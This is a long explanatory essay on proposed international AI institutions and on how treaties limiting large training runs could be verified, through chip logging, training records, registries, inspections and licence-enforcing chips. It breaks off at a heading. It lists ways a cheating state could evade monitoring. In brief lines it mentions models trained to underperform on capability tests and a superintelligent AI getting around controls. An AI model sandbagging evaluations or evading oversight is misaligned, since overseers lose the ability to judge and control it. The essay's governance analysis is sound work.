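Several proposals would have rival researchers work in the same laboratory. The AI Safety Project proposed by Ho and colleagues would do this only for safety research. Leading companies would have to grant access to their models, and visiting scientists might copy the weights or learn how to reproduce them. The project could also draw safety specialists away from the companies whose systems most need their attention. Ho and colleagues suggest dual appointments to limit this loss. They also note that some safety research can be done with older models or without access to the weights.

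Other proposed institutions would build advanced AI. LAION, an open-source AI network, called for the United States and its allies to set up a supercomputing centre with at least 100,000 AI chips, overseen by elected institutions. If each chip delivered 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, the centre could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

LAION's centre would not stop anyone else from training a model, just as CERN doesn't stop anyone else from building an accelerator. Seeing competitors pool their resources could give a country outside the project a reason to hurry. Ho and colleagues suggest, however, that a neutral coalition with advanced technology might calm a race, because a state that fell behind would have less to fear. That depends on the state belonging to the coalition and trusting it to share the technology.

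Miotti's proposed Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC), as Maas and Villalobos describe it, would run the world's only facility for research on advanced AI and release only what it had shown to be safe. A global moratorium would bar everyone else from building systems above a set compute threshold. Daniel Dewey had earlier suggested a joint project with a monopoly on hazardous AI development, in the spirit of the Baruch Plan, but admitted that it might be politically impossible.

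MAGIC has the same difficulties as that plan, and its single facility adds another, because the host country would be well placed to seize it. The Atomic Development Authority would have spread its plants across countries. MAGIC's members would also need to know that nobody was breaking the moratorium, so even the most ambitious version of a CERN for AI would need inspectors, as an IAEA for AI would.

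### The IPCC: can a panel keep pace?

A scientific panel requires much less of states, which do not have to give up weapons or admit inspectors. Governments that agree about a danger may also find it easier to negotiate limits later.

For one recent IPCC assessment, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers on climate change. Ho and colleagues thought research on the risks of advanced AI was too limited to support anything similar, and suggested that their Commission begin by organizing conferences and publishing research agendas. Roberts pointed out that almost two decades of international scientific assessments had preceded the IPCC. Bak-Coleman and colleagues saw access to data as a further obstacle, because companies own much of the information researchers need about digital technologies, whereas climate researchers have rich data.

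The IPCC's review procedures give it authority but also make it slow. Government representatives review its key summaries with scientists line by line, and any change must fit the underlying scientific report. Kemp and colleagues proposed an AI panel that would publish a full assessment every three years and shorter special reports on urgent issues. At the pace of AI development in 2023, the full assessments would describe systems that developers had long since replaced, so the panel would have to rely mainly on its special reports.

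Political pressure could also be a problem. If governments nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, there would be no established discipline to help them resist it. Ho and colleagues considered a Commission worthwhile in most circumstances but doubted that one with broad political representation could reach consensus. They thought smaller, less formal panels might respond faster. Governments have since tried both forms, with the International AI Safety Report and a UN scientific panel.

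### Many institutions instead of one

Not everyone thought AI needed a new organization. AI already had the beginnings of what political scientists call a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no single authority above them. In mid-2023 the OECD, the G7 and the UN's telecommunication agency were discussing AI's opportunities and risks, while the main international standards bodies were writing technical standards. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands restricted sales of advanced chips or chip-making equipment to China.

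Supporters of this approach want to extend and coordinate existing bodies rather than build a central one. Maas and Villalobos, who study new institutions, concede that recent practice favours this approach, since states increasingly prefer to extend existing rules and bodies, and the United States has moved from treaties towards non-binding agreements. Proposals modelled on organizations founded decades ago can fail to account for how much has changed. Technical work may also survive political rivalry better than a new agency would, since American and Chinese experts readily cooperate on technical AI standards, while their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones.

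This approach resembles the 2020 advice of Cihon and colleagues to watch whether existing institutions would coordinate on their own. In 2023, Ho and colleagues matched existing international efforts to their eight functions. They found bodies that built consensus and set standards, and export controls that restricted inputs, but nothing that monitored compliance. Better coordination among existing bodies would not fill that gap, because none of them had inspectors for AI.

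### What would an inspector look at?

The proposals describe the organizations in far more detail than the inspections. Ho and colleagues recognized that satellites and intelligence would probably not be enough and that states would have to negotiate access. They also knew that negotiations over verifying the ban on chemical weapons had been difficult, and that those over biological weapons had failed. They hoped that automated monitoring might examine large training runs without exposing secrets, but referred readers to other researchers, including Yonadav Shavit, for the technical side. Guest proposed an international agency and mentioned on-site inspections and mechanisms built into chips, while the MAGIC proposal included a compute threshold.

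Suppose that a treaty bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and an inspector enters a declared data centre with 29,000 AI chips. She can count the chips and compare their numbers with a registry. She can see from the electricity meter that they are busy, but not whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions. If they are training one, she doesn't know how long the run has been going on, or whether a second site is doing part of it. The operator can tell her, but she can't check its answers.

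## 2023: large training runs become the thing to inspect

An inspector in that position needs evidence from the chips themselves. Two papers from spring 2023 examined how she might get it and whether states would let her. Both covered only training runs that need thousands of specialized chips, because chips are easier to track than data or algorithms.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) looked for precedents in nonproliferation treaties, American arms limitation treaties with the Soviet Union and later Russia, and bans on nuclear tests. He did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team.

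For each type, the strongest system in wide use has had no known major failure. But few states have tried to cheat these systems, so the record is thin:

- Baker knew of only one state, Iran, that had pursued nuclear weapons while the IAEA had its stronger inspection powers there. Iran denies seeking a bomb. Inspectors found unexplained traces of processed uranium at three sites.
- Under the three American-Russian treaties with extensive inspections, one side has accused the other of serious secret cheating only once. The United States said that Russia had developed a missile banned by the INF Treaty, 26 years after the treaty took effect.
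- The test-ban treaty's worldwide monitoring stations detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

Weaker systems did worse. While the IAEA was inspecting only declared nuclear facilities, it missed secret ones built by Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Yet Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from a site under full safeguards. States cheated elsewhere, and the IAEA learns of suspect sites mainly from national intelligence agencies. An AI inspectorate would probably need such tips too.

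### Baker's qualified optimism

Baker then asked whether the objections that states had raised in nuclear negotiations would be harder to answer for AI. He focused on secrecy, cost, and the lack of legal powers and precedents.

Nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear plants to the IAEA, and the United States and the Soviet Union disclosed the locations of their missile bases to each other. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. Data centres would similarly need a way to confirm compliance without exposing code or data.

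Baker compared the inspection workload with that of the IAEA, which was carrying out about 2,900 inspections a year. Estimates of the number of large data centres in the world ranged from 100 to 1,000. He also considered an extreme case in which the world had 2.5 billion AI chips. To have a 90% chance of catching a violation that used 100,000 chips for a year, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 chips annually. For a violation that used 10,000 chips, they would have to examine 580,000. He roughly estimated that the IAEA already examined about 140,000 items a year, plus 25,000 seals. These figures leave out the cost of building the necessary features into chips and any slowdown in the chips' work.

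Inspection powers can build on earlier precedents. The first IAEA safeguards covered only research reactors, at a time when states would have regarded unannounced inspections as a violation of their sovereignty. The agency's powers then grew, fastest where it already had some authority.

Baker concluded that preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties to ones that nuclear arms control had managed, on two conditions. Someone must develop private, secure and affordable ways to check hardware. States must also set up an initial system, even an incomplete one, with flexible powers so that they can strengthen it quickly when they have the political will.

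He called this "qualified optimism", and the qualifications are large. For each difficulty he found some nuclear agreement that had overcome it, but that doesn't mean a single AI agreement could overcome them all. Meeting his first condition would also require solving most of the technical problem. He thought states would accept a smaller verification burden for AI than for nuclear weapons as long as AI security remained a low priority.

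*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects to the nuclear analogy because nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, while no comparable method can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. This is a serious objection to rules about how a model behaves, but a weaker one to limits on the size of a training run, because inspectors can at least count chips.

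### Snapshots, records and inspections

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, addressed Baker's first condition. The title refers to a language model that DeepMind had described the year before. Shavit wanted a system that could catch a rule-breaking training run even if the prover had help from government hackers. He assumed that the prover would cheat only if it could still appear to comply.

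Shavit proposed collecting the evidence on the chips themselves. A large model doesn't fit into one chip's memory, so developers spread its weights over many chips. At random moments, a chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, would pause the chip and copy the weights it holds into the owner's storage. If the timing weren't random, the owner could swap in harmless weights just before each copy. The firmware would also compute a hash of the copy, a short string of digits that changes if the file changes, and store the hash in memory that the owner can't alter. Nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash, so if an inspector later asks for the copy, only the genuine one will match.

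An inspector can learn nothing from a fragment of a model alone, so the prover must also keep a record of the training run, which Shavit called a training transcript. It contains the settings, the training data in the order of use, and checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights saved at intervals. Training is almost deterministic, so the declared run should produce the weights that the chip logged.

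To check this, inspectors would start from one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next, and see whether the result is close enough to the original checkpoint. It won't be identical, because small variations in the hardware make every run slightly different. Inspectors can't repeat the whole run, since that would take as much computing power as the original.

Once inspectors trust the record, they can use it to check many kinds of rules. An agreement might limit total compute, forbid certain training data, or require approval for any model that scores above a set level on a test of dangerous abilities.

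The record contains the secrets a developer wants to protect, so Shavit proposed doing the checks on a neutral cluster, a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The prover would first give the verifier only hashes of its files. Later it would load the files onto the cluster, which would confirm that they match the hashes, run the checks and report a pass or a fail. This would ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, provided neither side had secretly tampered with the cluster.

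The inspectors would choose chips at random and ask for them by serial number. They could visit the data centre, or the owner could send the chips to a neutral site to keep foreigners out of the building. The inspectors would confirm each chip's serial number, read its log and look for signs of tampering. Signals from the chip would not be enough, because someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features, but most ways of doing so leave physical damage that an inspector could find.

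### How many chips to check

Inspectors need to find only one chip with evidence of a violation. Suppose 1% of all chips hold such evidence. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that none of them holds evidence is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that does.

| Share of chips holding evidence | Chips to check for a 95% chance | Chance of success with 300 checks |
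|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | almost 100% |
| 1% | 299 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3% |

For small shares, the number of chips to sample is roughly 3 divided by the share. For a given share, it hardly depends on the total number of chips. The IAEA samples containers of nuclear material on the same principle, and Baker reports that the agency aims for a 90–95% chance of detection for the most sensitive kinds of material.

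In Shavit's version the share has two parts:

share = *H*/(*aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ))

The first part is the fraction of chips that took part in the run. *H* is the size of the run in FLOP, *a* is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day, *T* is the length of the run in days and *C* is the total number of chips. The second part is the probability that a participating chip has logged at least one snapshot, where *f* is the average number of snapshots a day and *T*ₘ is the number of days between rounds of inspection. If chips log a snapshot every ten days on average and a round takes place every 30 days, this probability is 95%.

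Shavit calculated how many chip checks a year would be needed for a 90% chance of detecting a training run within 30 days of its end, in a world with 10 million Nvidia H100 chips. A run of about 10^25 FLOP would require 77,200 checks. A run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, which uses many more chips, would require only 6,020. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would require 2.43 million, so the method suits only the largest runs.

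He also estimated how many inspectors this would take. If chips became three times as fast, catching a run of 10^25 FLOP would require about 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector a year, that means 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate assumes a world stock of 10 million such chips. With 100 million, catching the same run would take about 2,320 inspectors, unless the parties also raised the threshold tenfold.

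A prover might try to hide a training run by using fewer chips for longer. Shavit found that this lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, because a longer run goes through more rounds of inspection. Several companies or countries could also each contribute a few chips to a shared run. To catch them, inspectors would have to sample the world's chips as if they all had a single owner.

The calculation guarantees detection only for runs at least twice the size of the limit, because a snapshot from the first half of a run doesn't prove that the run went on to exceed the limit. The verifier can allow for this by halving its threshold. A more serious problem is that inspectors may detect a run only after training has finished, when the prover already has the model. To catch a run in progress, they would have to set a lower threshold and sample continuously.

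### Tracking chips from the factory

Random sampling can't find a chip that isn't on the list, so Shavit wanted an international group of governments to keep a directory of who owns each AI chip. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or less, the kind suited to efficient training. Monitors would count the chips these factories made and follow them through packaging and delivery. If any went missing, the last holder would be responsible. Owners would report resales and losses, and the random inspections would show whether the directory was still accurate.

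Baker worked out this part in more detail, using methods from nuclear verification:

- A factory might report fewer chips than it makes. Instruments on the machines could record output, and monitors could track purchases of materials and watch the exits.
- A state might build a secret factory. Satellites could look for the construction, and suppliers of chip-making equipment could report their sales.
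- A data centre might move chips to a hidden site. Inspectors could name serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. A minimum holding period would stop the operator from claiming that it had just shipped them elsewhere.
- An owner might pretend to have destroyed old chips. Inspectors could watch the destruction.

Chips that did reach a hidden site would still need a building and equipment, which satellites or purchase records might reveal. Baker counted at least five layers of defence against undeclared chips and three against tampering, and he tentatively judged the system highly reliable. He meant to show that such a system could work and did not recommend adopting it. The number of layers is a weak measure of reliability when one government has power over the factory, the transport and the data centre, because that government could try to defeat several layers at once.

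Any directory would also start late, because companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023. Shavit noted that many of these chips lacked the security features his proposal required and that governments might be unable to find them all. The combined computing power of these older chips limits how small a training run inspectors could reliably detect.

### What Shavit left to be invented

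Shavit's design assumes that the most dangerous models will continue to need very large training runs, and that those runs will continue to need data-centre chips. Later researchers have disputed the first assumption. In 2023, an H100 could exchange data with other chips at 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 64 for a leading gaming chip, so training on gaming chips was possible but slow and costly. The design doesn't cover small models, and it can't stop anyone from copying or using a model once it exists.

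Shavit described his paper as a high-level design that isolates a set of open problems. One is that the same chips also run other heavy computations, such as climate models, and he knew of no straightforward way to tell these from training. Until someone finds a way, some chips would have to be exempt from logging. The system could then show only that no forbidden training took place on the chips that the prover lets the verifier monitor. That might reassure a regulator dealing with a cooperative company, but a rival state would want to know about the exempt chips.

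The firmware must find the weights in the chip's memory, but different programs store them in different places. The verifier must also trust that the chip's manufacturer has not built in a secret way to switch off the logging, which is hard if the manufacturer is in the prover's country. Researchers have since worked on such chip features in more detail.

Whether developers comply could depend on the cost. Shavit thought they would accept an overhead of 1% of their training costs much more readily than one of 20%.

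The largest gap was that nobody had a proven and efficient way to detect a fake training record. Shavit thought secrecy might help in the meantime, because the prover must commit to its record without knowing which tests the verifier will apply. The verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does.

### Proving what a model learned from

*Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers mostly made general claims about their training data that outsiders couldn't verify. The idea of checking such claims against a record of the training came from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which dealt with disputes over model ownership. Someone who trained a model can keep its checkpoints, its settings and a list of the data used at each step, which a thief with only the finished model wouldn't have. A third party can settle the dispute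 by repeating a few stretches of the training, which takes far less computation than repeating all of it.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) also proposed that a public data trust could use the method to check that a developer had trained only on the trust's data. But researchers had found ways to forge the proofs with little computation, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed making them harder to forge as future work.

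Forging a training record is easier in treaty verification because a cheating prover did train the model and has the true record to work from. It may also be willing to use more computing power on the fake than on the original run.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tried to meet this higher standard for the training data, one part of the record. Their goal, which they called proof-of-training-data, was a protocol that an honest prover would nearly always pass and a prover lying about its data would nearly always fail, however much computing power it could realistically use. The protocol they proposed is a set of practical tests, and they don't claim to have proved that it meets this goal.

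The prover hands over its data, code and checkpoints, and the verifier applies three kinds of check:

1. **The starting point.** Before training, the prover computes a hash of the whole dataset and uses it to generate both the model's initial weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different order. A prover therefore can't train on forbidden data and afterwards find an innocent dataset that fits the same checkpoints, except by guessing.
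2. **Traces of memory.** A model does slightly better on data it has just seen. For each example, the verifier takes the model's average error on data that the prover kept out of training and subtracts its error on that example. The difference should jump at the first checkpoint after the model saw the example, and then fade. An invented checkpoint shows no jump.
3. **Repeated training.** The verifier retrains the segments that look suspicious, for instance because the weights moved unusually far.

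Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, a small language model, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and one billion weights. The memory effect appeared in both GPT-2 and Pythia and was clearer in larger models, though it weakened towards the end of training. Testing 1% of the data was enough to detect it. The first two checks used 1.3% as much computing power as the original training, and retraining segments adds to that.

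They then simulated several kinds of cheating. In one, the prover joined two separate runs into a single record to hide the data used early in the second. The weights jumped at the join, and the model showed no memory of the data it had supposedly seen earlier. When the prover smoothed over the jump with invented checkpoints, those checkpoints failed the memory test. The same test detected segments in which the prover had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data.

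Undeclared extra data was harder to detect, because the verifier can't use the memory test on data it doesn't know about. But when Choi and colleagues added either 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% computer code to one segment, retraining exposed the addition.

A prover that adds a modest amount of data in only a few segments would escape detection. A prover might also escape by combining several methods of cheating, making small direct changes to the weights, or misreporting the settings of the run. A small addition of data hardly matters for a limit on the size of a run, since it barely changes the total, but it matters much more for a ban on a particular kind of data, where it could be the whole violation.

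The experiments were also tiny. The GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, which is about 15 million times less than a run of 10^26 FLOP. And the first check doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because the prover can't hash data that doesn't exist yet. The protocol therefore covers less of a training run when the developer relies more on reinforcement learning.

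Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier may see the training data, weights and code and will keep them secret, an arrangement a rival state would not accept. They suggest using the neutral cluster from Shavit's design to address this but leave it to later work. Whoever checks the run would also need hardware that can reproduce parts of it, which may be hard to obtain if the prover uses chips it designed itself.

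## 2024: the first catalogues of verification methods

Shavit's scheme needed new chip firmware, a directory of every AI chip and a reliable way to detect fake training records, none of which existed in 2023. In 2024, researchers began listing other methods a state could use to verify an agreement. Wasil and colleagues published ten in August. In November, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) described many more, up to a hundred by a later count. Scher and Thiergart worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone.

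### Ten methods for two violations

Wasil and colleagues wanted to detect unauthorized training, such as a run above a compute threshold or without a licence, and unauthorized data centres, such as those with more computing power than the agreement allows.

"Verification methods for international AI agreements" groups the methods by whose consent the verifier needs. A state can use national technical means without anyone's consent. Access-dependent methods require the suspected state to admit inspectors, and hardware-dependent methods require the countries that make advanced chips to accept rules about chip design.

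| Group | Method | What it could detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Satellite and aerial images | Undeclared data centres and chip factories | Owners can build underground or hide the cooling |
| | Whistleblowers | Either violation | Insiders may know little or fear retaliation |
| | Energy monitoring | Large data centres, perhaps unusual activity at known ones | Unproven for this purpose |
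| | Customs data | Unexplained imports of chips | Misses chips made at home |
| | Financial intelligence | Unexplained purchases of hardware | Buyers can use shell companies |
| Access-dependent | Data-centre inspections | Oversized sites, and training if the chips keep logs | The host can refuse, or hide things first |
| | Chip-factory inspections | How many chips a factory makes, and of what kind | Needs rare expertise and exposes trade secrets |
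| | AI developer inspections | Unauthorized training | Staff can quickly change or hide software |
| Hardware-dependent | Chip location tracking | Chips at undeclared sites | Owners may fake the location, and older chips lack the feature |
| | Chip-based reporting | Forbidden workloads, or too many chips linked together | False alarms, altered firmware and older chips |

Wasil and colleagues drew the list from reading about AI and older treaties and from informal interviews, and they don't claim it is complete. Their summary chart has twelve methods because it adds national intelligence services and splits chip-based reporting into two.

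Scher and Thiergart give a precedent for each method, but some of the precedents bear little resemblance to a treaty between rivals. For whistleblowers, the precedent is an American programme that pays people who report financial fraud 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. An engineer who exposed a secret government project would take a much greater risk. Scher and Thiergart suggest guaranteeing such people asylum.

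The closest precedent for chip-based reporting is a line of Nvidia graphics cards whose firmware and drivers could detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The cards show that a chip can recognize one kind of workload, but they were not designed to withstand a government with its own chip laboratories.

Wasil and colleagues suggested combining methods so that each covers the others' weaknesses, like stacked slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. Suppose satellites and electricity data each have a 60% chance of revealing a hidden site. If their failures are independent, both will miss it 16% of the time. But a state that builds underground, next to its own power station, might defeat both, in which case the second method adds little. A catalogue that lists evasion techniques method by method can't show how often one technique would defeat several methods. Wasil and colleagues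 recommended exercises in which one team tries to cheat and another tries to catch it. Several designs from 2025 were meant to combine methods in layers.

### Access in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart organized their report around three things an agreement might need to establish: where the chips are, that known chips aren't being used for a large training run, and that a test of a model is authentic. They assume that a cheating state may spend billions of dollars to avoid detection. Ideally, verification would make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long.

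They also assume worldwide political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. On that basis they rate each method's feasibility and estimate how long it would take to design and introduce. "High" means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. "Low" means the method is politically intractable or technically very difficult. They have "low confidence" in most of these ratings, which they describe as quick estimates.

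Their main argument is that inspectors with enough access can often replace technology that isn't ready. This is useful if governments need an agreement soon, but the methods that states could introduce first tend to be the ones that give foreign inspectors the most access to facilities, which raises the transparency-security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

### Locating the chips

In the low-technology version, states declare which data centres hold AI chips and how many chips they hold. Inspectors visit, check a random sample of the chips against the declaration, and install cameras to detect whether anyone later adds or removes chips. Monitors can also watch the exits, as the Americans did at Votkinsk. Scher and Thiergart rate all of this highly. They think a registry and chip counts could be ready within a year and exit monitoring within two. The work would be easier if owners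 moved their chips into fewer buildings, which they could do without giving up ownership.

In the high-technology version, a chip reports its location. Servers in known places send it a signal and time the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key, so nobody has to enter the building. This method also gets a high rating, but with an estimate of two to four years, because a government that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart doubted that the chips available in 2024 were secure enough to prevent that.

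Either way, they would follow chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres. There are few chip factories but tens of thousands of data centres, most of them without AI chips. A hidden site could also generate its own power. They estimated that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply. They thought searching for buildings might work if the agreement only had to cover sites with more than about 50,000 AI chips.

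### Ruling out a large training run

Once inspectors have found the chips, the simplest ways to rule out a large training run are to switch the chips off or read the code running on them. Neither needs new technology, but chips that are off earn no revenue, and the code may be among a government's most sensitive secrets.

Scher and Thiergart find limiting the speed of network connections the most promising low-technology method. Inspectors would have the operator divide a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and a slow link to the outside. The slow links would hinder a training run spread over many pods, because the pods have to keep sharing adjustments to the model's weights. They would interfere much less with a pod that only answers questions, since it only sends out text.

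For example, one round of adjustments to a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, comes to 200 gigabytes. Sending that over a link of 10 megabytes a second takes more than five hours, and a large training run needs many thousands of rounds. Sending text to ten thousand users at 200 bytes a second each takes only 2 megabytes a second.

Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code. The rating is high, although the report's table says the method would take less than a year and its appendix says less than two. It has several drawbacks:

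- The limits might rule out models that produce images or video, which need more bandwidth.
- Better techniques for training over slow connections would force the parties to tighten the limits.
- Developers might come to spend most of their compute on having existing models write training data. That is inference, so the limits wouldn't slow it.

The main high-technology method is recomputation, in which a neutral cluster like Shavit's repeats samples of the declared work. Scher and Thiergart rate it as medium and estimate one to five years. It was unclear what would convince both sides that nobody in the supply chain had tampered with the cluster's chips. A prover could also hide other work in the gap between declared and actual computation. Chips often repeat operations to save memory, so a run declared as 10^25 FLOP may take 1.5 × 10^25.

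Measuring power draw and network traffic would reveal much less than reading the code. But Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could disguise training as inference by accepting a slowdown of perhaps 20%. They therefore propose a compromise. Inspectors would briefly read the code while recording the chips' power draw and traffic, then rely on the instruments and ask to see the code again only if the readings change. Inspectors who had seen the code might have to live on site for a time, with limited contact with home.

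They rate this compromise as high, at under two years. Earlier experiments had identified workloads from such measurements, but nobody in those experiments was trying to disguise anything.

Chips that could run models but not train them would make much of this unnecessary. MIRI's *Summary*, an informal version of the report from March 2026, describes a growing market for chips specialized for inference, such as those from Groq. These chips would probably be inefficient for training, but a determined state might still use them for it, so an agreement would need chips deliberately designed to be bad at training.

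### Testing the right model

States might also agree to let each other test their models for dangerous abilities. A developer could cheat by submitting a weaker model than the one it uses. The developer also has to protect its weights, and the testers have to keep their questions secret.

In the low-technology version, inspectors watch while the developer's staff run the tests. To confirm that this is the right model, the inspectors need a lot of access, which could let them steal it. The high-technology version uses a secure enclave, which computes a hash of the model's weights and code during the test. Inspectors compare this hash with one from the model in everyday use. Scher and Thiergart rate this as medium, at one to four years. Nvidia's H100 already had such an enclave in 2024, which was progress since the Brundage report of 2020. But the enclave worked on only one chip at a time,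 and Nvidia had not designed it to resist advanced physical attacks.

Even with the right model in a secure enclave, the test may miss what the model can do. The testers may not know how to draw out its full abilities, or the developer may have trained it to perform badly on the test. In 2026 MIRI wrote that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

Scher and Thiergart also suggested that states could agree to train their AI systems to refuse to help anyone break a treaty. They rated this as medium and estimated that it would take "1–100?" years. Most of the methods in their report needed years of research and development, and Scher and Thiergart didn't expect any to withstand a superintelligent AI trying to get around it.

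### How small a hidden site can be

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory compared eight proposals, including both 2024 catalogues, and sorted their methods by the problem each one addresses. They found 15 kinds of measure for keeping monitored chips within the rules, 11 for bringing new chips under monitoring and only 8 for finding hidden ones. Most of the proposals overlapped heavily. Koopmanschap and Barten then asked how small a facility could be before the methods stopped working.

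They think that controlling monitored chips and tracking new ones will remain feasible even for small facilities. If inspectors can't tell what a monitored data centre is doing, its power can be cut. If new chips can't be tracked, production can be halted, since three firms make the specialized memory that AI chips need and one firm, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-making machines.

Both answers assume that this someone has the authority to act. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, consumer graphics cards, the response to a violation, and how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home. Their favourable ratings therefore apply to a regime that the rivals have already accepted, and give little indication of whether they would accept it.

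They are less hopeful about finding hidden chips. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled equipment, which look odd on a building of its size. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

The three papers had few tests to draw on. One was of an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The sample was small, and the result doesn't show how the classifier would perform against deliberate concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state trying to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might succeed. None of the three papers tested a complete verification system, and most tests of individual methods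 on real hardware came in 2025 and 2026.

A small hidden site matters more when the agreement's limit is lower. Four of the eight proposals cap training runs, at limits from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. If each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, as in the earlier examples, a site with 1,000 chips would need about 79 years to reach 10^27 but only 29 days to reach 10^24. The strictest proposal, a draft treaty that Scher co-wrote in 2025, is therefore the easiest to break from a building that would probably not be noticed in satellite images.

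The number of chips to find has also grown. Scher and Thiergart put the world's stock of high-performance AI chips in the low millions. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million from the research organization Epoch AI. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them, but had located only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. At the same speed per chip, a million chips working together could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days. The first inventory, which Scher and Thiergart thought inspectors could begin almost at once, would now be several times larger. They had advised governments to start tracking existing chips before any agreement existed, beginning with resales of H100s in 2025.

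## 2024 to 2026: building checks into AI chips

Inspectors would have less to count if each chip could prove its location and how much it had computed. In January 2024, two American policy organizations published reports on building such features into AI chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published *Secure, Governable Chips*, and ten days later RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into or attached to a chip that reports on or limits the chip's use.

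Both reports were mainly about American export controls, which had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. CNAS argued that broad controls hurt American chip companies and were hard to enforce, and that chips with built-in limits would let the government target particular users instead. It listed international agreements among the later uses of such chips. Under export controls, one government checks its customers, but under a treaty each rival must trust evidence from hardware that the other may have designed.

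### Keys, counters and licences

Most of these mechanisms depend on a secret key inside the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that Nvidia fuses keys into its H100 during manufacture. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware has a valid signature. It can also perform remote attestation by signing measurements, as Brundage and colleagues described in 2020.

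Nvidia now offers this as part of Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring data-centre chips. According to Nvidia, a program on the server collects measurements from the chip, which signs them with a certificate stored on the device. A service at Nvidia then compares them with values the company recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The check shows that a chip is genuine and its firmware unaltered, but not whether the chip is training a model. It works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the older H100.

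Metering means counting the operations a chip performs. The H100 already has counters for operations, network traffic, memory use and power. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter that a prover might try to alter, because engineers built them for debugging and firmware can access them.

A licence goes further, because the chip stops working normally without one. In the design that Ansari attributes to James Petrie, it works roughly like this:

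1. The chip generates a new random number.
2. A licensing authority signs a message that contains this number and an allowance of computation.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits.
4. Each computation uses up part of the allowance. When none is left, the chip stops until it gets a new licence.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. In RAND's version, which Ansari summarizes, a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its performance, so a 100-day training run would take about 27 years. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock. CNAS (2024) reports that in November 2023 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security used the security module of an Intel processor to block unauthorized use of an AI model.

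RAND's other mechanism, the "fixed set", would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a group of chips authorized in advance. It resembles the slow links between pods that Scher and Thiergart proposed later that year, but the chip itself would enforce the limit, so inspectors would not have to guard the cables.

If a single piece of firmware checks a chip's licence, an attacker has to defeat only that firmware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks for a licence and controls an essential circuit. Ansari reports that each block has about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. But Ansari doubts that 40,000 would be enough once designers add protection against attackers who measure a block's power use or disturb its voltage.

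### Protection against the owner

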